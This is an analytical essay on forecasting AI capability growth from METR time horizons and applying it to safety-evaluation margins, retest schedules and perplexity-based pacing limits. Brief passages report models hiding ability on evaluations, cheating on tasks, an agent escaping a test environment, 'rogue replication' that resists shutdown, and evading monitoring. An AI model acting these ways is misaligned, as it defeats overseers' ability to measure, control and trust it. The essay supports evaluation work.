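| o3 | April 2025 | 1h32m | about 2h |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2h17m | 3h34m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4h49m | about 5h20m |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | about 5.9h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12h |

(The last two figures include METR's correction of March 2026, which also lowered Opus 4.5 to 4.9 hours.)

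On the original tasks, the time horizon doubled every 197 days from o3 to GPT-5 and every 101 days from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, so growth seemed to have nearly doubled in speed. On the January tasks, the first step was the faster one, with a doubling time of 139 days compared with 188 for the second. GPT-5's result was good on those tasks, and Opus 4.5's was ordinary. A forecaster who turned pessimistic in August and optimistic in December was mostly responding to which tasks METR happened to have.

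Nobody could have known this in August 2025, but forecasters did know that GPT-5's interval extended about a factor of two in each direction. That was reason enough not to infer a change of pace from two consecutive models.

### How 421 forecasters did on 2025

Epoch AI reviewed a larger set of forecasts after the year ended. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts for the best benchmark scores at the end of the year. Scores in brackets include o3, which OpenAI had announced but not released. The last column is positive where models did better than the forecast.

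| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Miss in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | −0.5 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +1.0 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.6 |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.0 |

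Epoch AI considers the forecasting record good except on Cybench. In logits, forecasters overestimated SWE-bench Verified by about as much as they underestimated OSWorld, though the overestimate looks smaller in percentage points because it is near the top of the range. Someone who looked only at SWE-bench Verified, the best-known of the five benchmarks, would have found 2025 slightly disappointing, but results on the other four matched or beat expectations.

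Some respondents' written explanations are more instructive than the scores. Several of those who went wrong on Cybench relied on a feeling that the benchmark was hard instead of extending its trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing alarming cybersecurity scores. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected scores to saturate near 90% because benchmark scores usually climb quickly once they reach the steep part of their curve. Epoch AI could not find a clear reason why scores stopped at 81%, and advises forecasters not to learn much from that miss.

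Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the coming year about as accurately as those who expected them later.

The forecasters did worse on revenue than on benchmarks. Although they were among the people most optimistic about AI, their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion, 0.9 doublings higher. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that even a correct starting figure and the fastest growth rate that respondents commonly used would have produced only $19.2 billion.

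### Cotra's forecast and its reversal

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, forecast on January 14, 2026 that the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance that it would be less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be more than about 40. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of five hours. Extending the long-run trend from there gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised that a little because recent growth might be faster.

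Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. In early March, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true time horizon of AI agents would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

Her January forecast was about as uncertain as it should have been. The range from 15 to 40 hours corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings, slightly more than the 0.74 from Farmer and Lafond's formula for a forecast twelve months ahead. But on a bell curve of that width, a result above 100 hours has a probability of less than 1%, and within two months she thought such a result more likely than not.

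Opus 4.6's score could not justify so large a change. Her January forecast implied about 6.7 hours for a model released in early February, so the measured 12 hours was 0.85 doublings too high. METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours implies noise with a standard deviation of about 0.93 doublings. If her forecast had a standard deviation of half a doubling, the result gets a weight of 0.22, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 rises only to 7.6 hours. At her original pace, that raises the December forecast from 24 hours to about 27. The score is also weak evidence of a faster pace, because it is only 1.3 times as likely under a doubling time of three months as under the 5.8 months her forecast implied.

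Besides the overall score, Cotra also considered results on individual tasks and larger projects. The suite contained 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. AI agents had also built a C compiler and moved a large game to a new platform, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. She thought it implausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

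That evidence justifies a higher forecast, but it is hard to convert into a number of hours. People publicise the large projects that succeed, and those projects had unusually precise specifications. Cotra noted the precise specifications herself and said that her 100-hour figure referred to METR's less precisely specified tasks. A median of perhaps 40 or 50 hours would have been easier to defend given what she knew in March.

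Cotra also doubted that the measure would keep its meaning. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split among several people, while most projects that last months are already collections of shorter jobs. If so, an agent that could reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to keep working on projects of almost any length, with other agents dividing up the work. She thought this would probably not work completely, because somebody has to understand the whole project to divide it well.

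### The return to shorter forecasts

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast events were moving relative to their scenario. Their combined measures gave 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, which they summarised as 65%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. By July, with more data, they preferred 75% for the combined figure as well.

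This method avoids an all-or-nothing verdict, since a scenario with the wrong dates can still be useful about the order of events. But the forecast also depends on how one averages. The authors expected an automated coder in 2028 at 65% of the scenario's pace, and in mid-2027 at 75%.

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group had added METR's January tasks and the newest models, and both forecasters had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. They also mentioned the popularity of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release.

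Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he assumed an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new doubling time, which is more than a third of his whole revision. Opus 4.6 therefore brought his date forward twice, once through its score and once through his impression of it. The score is evidence of AI's current ability, while his impression informed his estimate of how much more ability is needed. But both come from the same model, and if it was unusually good at the tasks METR and Kokotajlo looked at, both adjustments share the resulting error.

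Greenblatt seems to have moved the same way. In the LessWrong discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader told a forecaster who had published an update after GPT-5 (apparently Greenblatt) that his timelines now seemed shorter than at the start of 2025.

Two reversals in eight months are far too few to show overreaction. Sound updates should not be predictable, so if a forecaster's delays were regularly followed by accelerations, readers could improve on the forecasts by ignoring the latest move. The autumn delay also had a good reason, which still held after the spring reversal: the repaired model was better than the broken one.

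By August, the group had largely stopped relying on time horizons. Its members could not agree on which horizon an automated coder would need, or even on whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. In a simplified version of this method, the speed-up's excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up was 2, that its excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. This method has a clearer target than time horizons do, but the estimate of the current speed-up depends heavily on what employees say about their own productivity.

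METR's reports on individual models had also changed. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. That judgement rested mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and on what Anthropic told METR in a questionnaire and an interview. METR also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. These judgements are useful, but forecasters cannot compare a "substantial step" with a trend that is forecast in doublings.

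### The forecasts of November 2026

The largest revision of the two years followed METR's report that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, had given even odds of reaching it by the end of 2028. The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

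The report was far out of line with their model's forecasts. METR had guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues converted into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The speed-up put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the same group had recently judged that reality was behind that scenario.

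They forecast the new date in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress without further acceleration gave a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Extending employees' estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up gave a median of February 2027, or later if the runs also had to match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

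The result for February 2027 gives METR's estimate too much weight. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is a speed-up from AI of between 1.2 and 2.4. If the August forecast had a median of 1.25 and METR's range covers 95% of the uncertainty, the two estimates are about equally precise, and averaging them gives a speed-up of about 1.5. This assumes that the old model was sound, which is doubtful because a result occurred that had less than a 4% chance under that model. Lifland and colleagues therefore looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

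A large revision was still reasonable. The straight-line forecast gives a date in 2027 without assuming a feedback loop, and the other simple methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But nearly all of these methods depend on figures from one company, some of which only METR has been able to check. The authors also wrote that they had published in a hurry and that the modelling might contain errors.

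Naam's November 21 comparison with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures also covered *AI 2027*. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's, a gap of almost seven doublings. Both comparisons can be right, because *AI 2027* overestimated horizons but also underestimated how much AI could do with short ones. It assumed that AI would speed up research only once it could do very long tasks, whereas at Anthropic the speed-up seems to have come while horizons in everyday work were still short.

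### What 27 hours means for the earlier forecasts

METR's November 20 update put the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours. Cotra's January median of 24 hours looks close, but her March guess of over 100 hours looks far too high. Greenblatt's pace of one doubling every 170 days also looks close, since it leads from GPT-5's revised horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes to about 24 hours by that date.

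But METR had changed its tasks again, so the new figures do not continue the old series. At the pace Kinniment and colleagues found on the new tasks, horizons would double two and a half times in the nine months between Opus 4.6 and the November models. A model on that trend in February would therefore have had a horizon of about five hours. Unless Opus 4.6 was far above the trend, its 12-hour horizon on the January tasks is about 2.5 times what it would be on the new ones.

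Five hours is also close to 5 hours 9 minutes, the lowest of Alexander Barry's alternative figures for Opus 4.6. This somewhat supports his suspicion that the January suite overstated the newest models' abilities, although the new tasks may just be harder for AI than older tasks of the same length.

Converted back at the same ratio, the November result of 27 hours becomes about 68 hours on the January tasks. That is 1.5 doublings above Cotra's January median and a little over half a doubling below 100 hours. Her first forecast was therefore closer on the new tasks, while her second was closer on the January tasks. The comparison on the January tasks is fairer because METR was using them when she made both forecasts, but it relies on a rough conversion to a suite that was unreliable above 16 hours.

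## How to act on a safety evaluation while the growth rate is uncertain

Developers decide whether to release a model partly on the basis of safety evaluations, which test whether it could do something dangerous, such as carry out a serious cyberattack. They have to decide before anyone knows the growth rate, and they may not be able to undo a mistake, whereas a forecaster who misreads a low score can correct the forecast when the next model comes out. When the score is low, developers have to work out both how capable the model is and how careful to be, and these two questions are easy to confuse.

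The weighting formula gives an estimate of 2.1 hours for the model that scored 1.5, whether an error would be harmless or would kill thousands of people. The estimate alone therefore can't determine how careful to be, which depends on how much harm an error could do and on what the developer may build before the next test.

Suppose a model scores well below the danger threshold, the level of ability at which it could do severe harm without further safeguards. The next evaluation is six months away. If growth is slow, the developer's models will still be below the threshold by then, but if it is fast, they will cross it. The developer can pay for stronger security and monitoring now, at a cost of 1, or wait. Crossing the threshold without safeguards costs 20. (All these numbers are invented.)

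| Choice | Cost if growth is slow (90% chance) | Cost if growth is fast (10% chance) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait six months | 0 | 20 | 2 |

Waiting costs twice as much on average as buying the safeguards now, even though they will probably turn out to be unnecessary. They are worth buying whenever the chance of fast growth exceeds their cost divided by the harm they would prevent, which here is 1/20, or 5%. If they would prevent only 80% of the harm, the chance has to exceed 6.25%. This calculation does not raise the estimate of the model's ability.

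A disappointing score still matters to the decision. If the chance of fast growth was 20% before the test, a result 2.7 times as probable under slow growth as under fast growth lowers it to 8.5%, and the safeguards are still worth buying. A second, independent result of the same strength would lower it to 3%, and waiting would then be the better choice.

An evaluator who estimates the chance at 3% might round it up to 10% to be safe. The table would then favour the safeguards, but only because the evaluator had counted the severity of the harm twice, once in the harm value of 20 and again in the inflated probability. This has the same effect as raising the harm from 20 to 67. Anyone who thinks 20 is too low should change that number openly, so that others can dispute it. An inflated probability or time horizon also misleads people who use it for other purposes, such as deciding whether a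 model is good enough to look for flaws in their software.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February notes that AI systems typically detect when they are being tested, and that capable models may hold back on evaluations. If so, low scores on dangerous tasks are more likely to understate a model's ability than to overstate it. An evaluator who suspects this should raise the estimate of the model's ability, but not add a further margin for the same suspicion.

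### How long an evaluation stays informative

An evaluation measures the models that exist on the day of the test. Over the next six months, time horizons grow by a factor of about 1.8 if they double every seven months, or 3.2 if they double every 3.6 months, the pace that Kinniment and colleagues reported. A developer who wants to rely on a result for six months therefore needs a score below the danger threshold by at least that factor. If the test result could also be off by a factor of two in either direction, the margin has to be twice as large, a factor of 3.6 or 6.3.

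The same reasoning gives a date for the next test:

months until retest = T × (log₂(D / H) − m)

T is the doubling time in months, D the danger threshold, H the measured horizon and m the allowance for noise, in doublings. The table uses an illustrative threshold of 100 hours. The 27 hours in the lower rows is the longest horizon METR reported for public models in November 2026.

| Measured horizon | Noise at 95% | Months until retest, 7-month doublings | Months until retest, 3.6-month doublings |
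|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | Factor of two each way | 16 | 8.4 |
| 10 hours | Factor of four each way | 9.3 | 4.8 |
| 27 hours | Factor of two each way | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| 27 hours | Factor of four each way | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the model's true horizon could already be 108 hours, so the evaluators need a better test before they can set any date.

Hyper-exponential growth hardly changes the first six months. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time, horizons grow 3.3 times in that period, compared with 3.2 times if the doubling time stays constant. But a safety margin that lasts six months at first will last five months the next time and 4.2 months after that, so a fixed six-month schedule gradually becomes too slow.

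Sudden jumps are a bigger problem for any schedule. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's scores on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Mythos Preview scored about eight points above Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months, so a safety margin meant to last from February to August would have been used up by April. Developers should therefore also retest whenever they train a model that is clearly better than the last one tested, without waiting for the scheduled date.

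A developer that doesn't know which growth rate will hold can weight each rate by its probability instead of planning for the fastest one. Suppose the developer gives the two rates even odds, the best model scored 27 hours, and the noise is a factor of two each way. After five months at the faster rate, the expected horizon is 71 hours, half a doubling below the threshold, and noise leaves a 16% chance that the true horizon is already above it. At the slower rate, the chance is about 1%, so the average is 9%. The average is 3% after four months and 18% after six. It passes the 5% from the first table after about four and a half months, so the developer should retest or put the safeguards in place by then.

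That date already reflects the severity of the harm, the noise and the chance of fast growth, so moving it even earlier because the stakes are high would be another case of counting caution twice.

### METR's six-month extrapolation

METR used a version of this reasoning when it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025. It considered two dangers: AI that made AI researchers more than ten times as productive, and "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire the resources to run independently of people and resist being shut down. METR concluded that GPT-5 and models developed from it in small steps were very unlikely to pose either danger unless the trend broke dramatically. METR (2025) wrote in its progress report for that summer that the approach would need considerable work as models rapidly became more capable.

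Three months later, METR applied the same approach to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and explained the calculation. The model had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR first checked that this fitted the trend. It then calculated a horizon for the model and a growth rate for OpenAI's models from each of many bootstrap samples. It started each projection 60 days before the model's release, because OpenAI might have been using an equally capable model internally by then. For each future date, METR took the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded.

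This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026, or 2.3 doublings above the measured horizon. Noise accounts for 1.1 of those doublings, the distance from the model's score to the top of its interval. METR thought most other reasonable versions of the calculation would give less than 20 hours, and considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for either danger.

METR justified that threshold by describing what a model with such a horizon would still fail at. For example, it would have less than a 50% chance of rebuilding a Flash video game just by playing it. Its 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long, so it would often fail at day-long tasks. Making researchers ten times as productive would require nearly full automation of engineering, because checking AI-written code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. METR also noted that agents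 able to solve hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

METR counted caution only once. It published 2 hours 42 minutes as its estimate of the model's ability and used the 13-hour figure only to test whether its conclusion would still hold if the model had been unlucky in the evaluation. It also looked for ways it might have underestimated the model. Counting runs in which the model cheated as successes raised the horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes, and removing seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Both figures are well inside the interval.

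The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the trend would continue. METR said that a breakthrough in algorithms or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend, and that it had been making such projections for only about eight months. METR relied partly on confidential information from OpenAI to rule out surprises and did not independently verify OpenAI's statements. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report.

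A retest is useful only if the new test can still distinguish models around the danger threshold. METR might not have been able to tell whether its worst case had come true, because that case was near the upper limit of what its tasks could measure. METR calculated this limit as the score of an imaginary agent that matched the best agent on every task. The result was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks, and the worst case lay between the two.

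By the following April, METR had new tasks but a similar problem. Anthropic reports that METR measured Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of those tasks. This result neither confirms nor refutes METR's worst-case bound, which covered only OpenAI's models. Sixteen hours is longer than the original worst case, but the worst case rises to 21 hours if the new tasks lengthened horizons as much as they did for GPT-5.

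The 20-hour argument no longer covers the best public models, which have 27-hour horizons. METR considered 20 hours safe but didn't say where the danger began, so these models aren't necessarily dangerous. But Cotra estimates that the recent acceleration at Anthropic requires about ten times as much research labour, which suggests that the first danger level may not have been far above 20 hours. If the threshold is uncertain by a factor of two each way, the combined allowance for error rises from one doubling to 1.4 doublings. The table's figure for a 27-hour horizon then falls from 3.2 months to 1.7 months.

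### Retesting in practice

METR has published its evaluations of individual models at uneven intervals. According to the list in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report came out three and a half months after the GPT-5 report. The next report on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came out on June 26, 2026, more than seven months later and about two months after the date of METR's worst-case projection. In seven months, horizons double at the slower pace and quadruple at the faster one.

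METR was by then changing its approach, and in its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) proposed periodic assessments of each company as a whole, based partly on extrapolation and partly on the company's own information. It carried out one round in February and March 2026 and another between August and October. Assessing a whole company makes it easier to include models the public cannot use, which may be the most capable.

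In Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well AI could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Someone who tested only released models would have missed the highest score.

The same report covered events only up to July 15, about a month before publication. Mowshowitz writes that this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like "quite a while". At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow by about a fifth in a month. That growth is small compared with measurement noise, but the delay uses up almost a third of a 3.2-month retest interval before anyone outside the company has read the result.

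### Limits based on perplexity

A rule can also depend on measured progress instead of the calendar, so that faster growth automatically brings the next check forward. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity for this purpose. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, also called the loss:

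log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of fragments in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th fragment before seeing it. A lower value is better.

Pachocki argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from pretraining, so overall progress depends mainly on getting better at predicting text. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on November 30. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

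Repeating a safety evaluation after a set amount of progress might work better than repeating it on fixed dates, because progress can speed up between the dates. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures for the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI had set a threshold that would take six months to reach at the old pace, its models would have reached it in less than four weeks at the new pace. A half-yearly schedule would have left the next five months unchecked.

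Loss also saturates less easily than benchmarks do. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has held up remarkably well as a measure while many benchmarks became obsolete.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), gives the details.

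Kaplan's first objection is that pretraining loss doesn't measure anything a model gains later from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but Anthropic scored their capabilities at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica adds that GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly the same loss. Their scores differ by 22 points, which is about 17 months of progress at the rate Anthropic's models were improving before Opus 4.5, and a limit on loss would have missed nearly all of it.

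The measure is also easy to game, because a developer can change its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in method.

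Kaplan's third concern is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Ivanov fitted the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, newer models gained 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best downloadable models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result barely changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web text instead of code. This partly answers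 the complaint that OpenAI's figures, which came from the company's own code, could be skewed because newer models train more heavily on code.

If time horizons slowed in the same proportion, a 3.6-month doubling time would lengthen to 6.9 months, close to the historical pace. This slowdown would be useful, but it would not stop a model from crossing a danger threshold. Ivanov calls it the most a limit could achieve, because companies would shift their efforts to whatever the limit did not cover. The leading companies' models may also behave differently from downloadable ones.

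Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on perplexity if a reasonable third party administers it, because companies could tighten an imperfect standard later. They worry most that researchers would continue to find better pretraining methods that the limit stopped them from using in their largest models. If a company then broke the rule, or if the limit were relaxed, capabilities could jump quickly back towards the old trend. They would therefore restrict research on such methods too. An evaluator working under a limit would have a similar problem, since scores might stay steady while months of unused progress built up, and the next retest might come too late.

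Kaplan would track three other measures alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures cover much of what loss misses, but they bring back the noise and saturation that make benchmark scores hard to interpret. Kaplan suggests combining them with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would give evaluators time to test the new model before its successor makes the results out of date.

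### The cost of acting before a test shows danger

Acting on an extrapolation means spending resources on protection against abilities that no test has found. The time-horizon line in *AI 2027* was nearly three doublings too high at the end of 2025. At one doubling every four months, someone who had set precautions by that line would have taken them almost a year early.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that rapid progress could push decision-makers into hasty responses, such as restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. A company that acts alone may also fall behind its rivals. OpenAI said its September pause in work on its most capable models had "a real competitive cost", though it paused because an AI agent had escaped a restricted test environment, not because of a forecast.

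The decision table should include these losses, which rule out some precautions. If halting a release carried a loss of 10 instead of 1, a halt would be justified only if the chance of fast growth exceeded 50%. An uncertain extrapolation can therefore justify better monitoring or an earlier retest without justifying a halt. But anyone who waits for a demonstrated danger before taking any precaution is assuming that waiting does no harm, and the developer may have been using the model for weeks by the time a test shows the danger.

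A retest can often reduce both costs. In the first table, adding safeguards now cost 1 and waiting cost 2 on average. Suppose the developer can instead retest after three months, before any model could have crossed the threshold, and add safeguards only if growth is fast. If the retest costs 0.2 and the probability of fast growth is 0.1, the average cost is 0.2 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.3.

That figure assumes a perfect test. If the retest missed fast growth a quarter of the time, the average cost would be about 0.78, still less than that of adding safeguards immediately. If it missed fast growth more than about 37% of the time, the developer would do better to add them now. A noisy test therefore favors acting earlier, even though it also makes a single low score less informative.

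Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start tracking how much of their research AI does and whether human oversight is keeping up, since benchmarks may not reflect either. They suggest sharing the most sensitive figures only with auditors or key government officials. With such records, a developer could tie each precaution to a measurement and decide in advance which result would end it. If the safeguards in the example rest on an estimated 10% chance of fast growth, the developer can drop them once a retest lowers the estimate below 5%.
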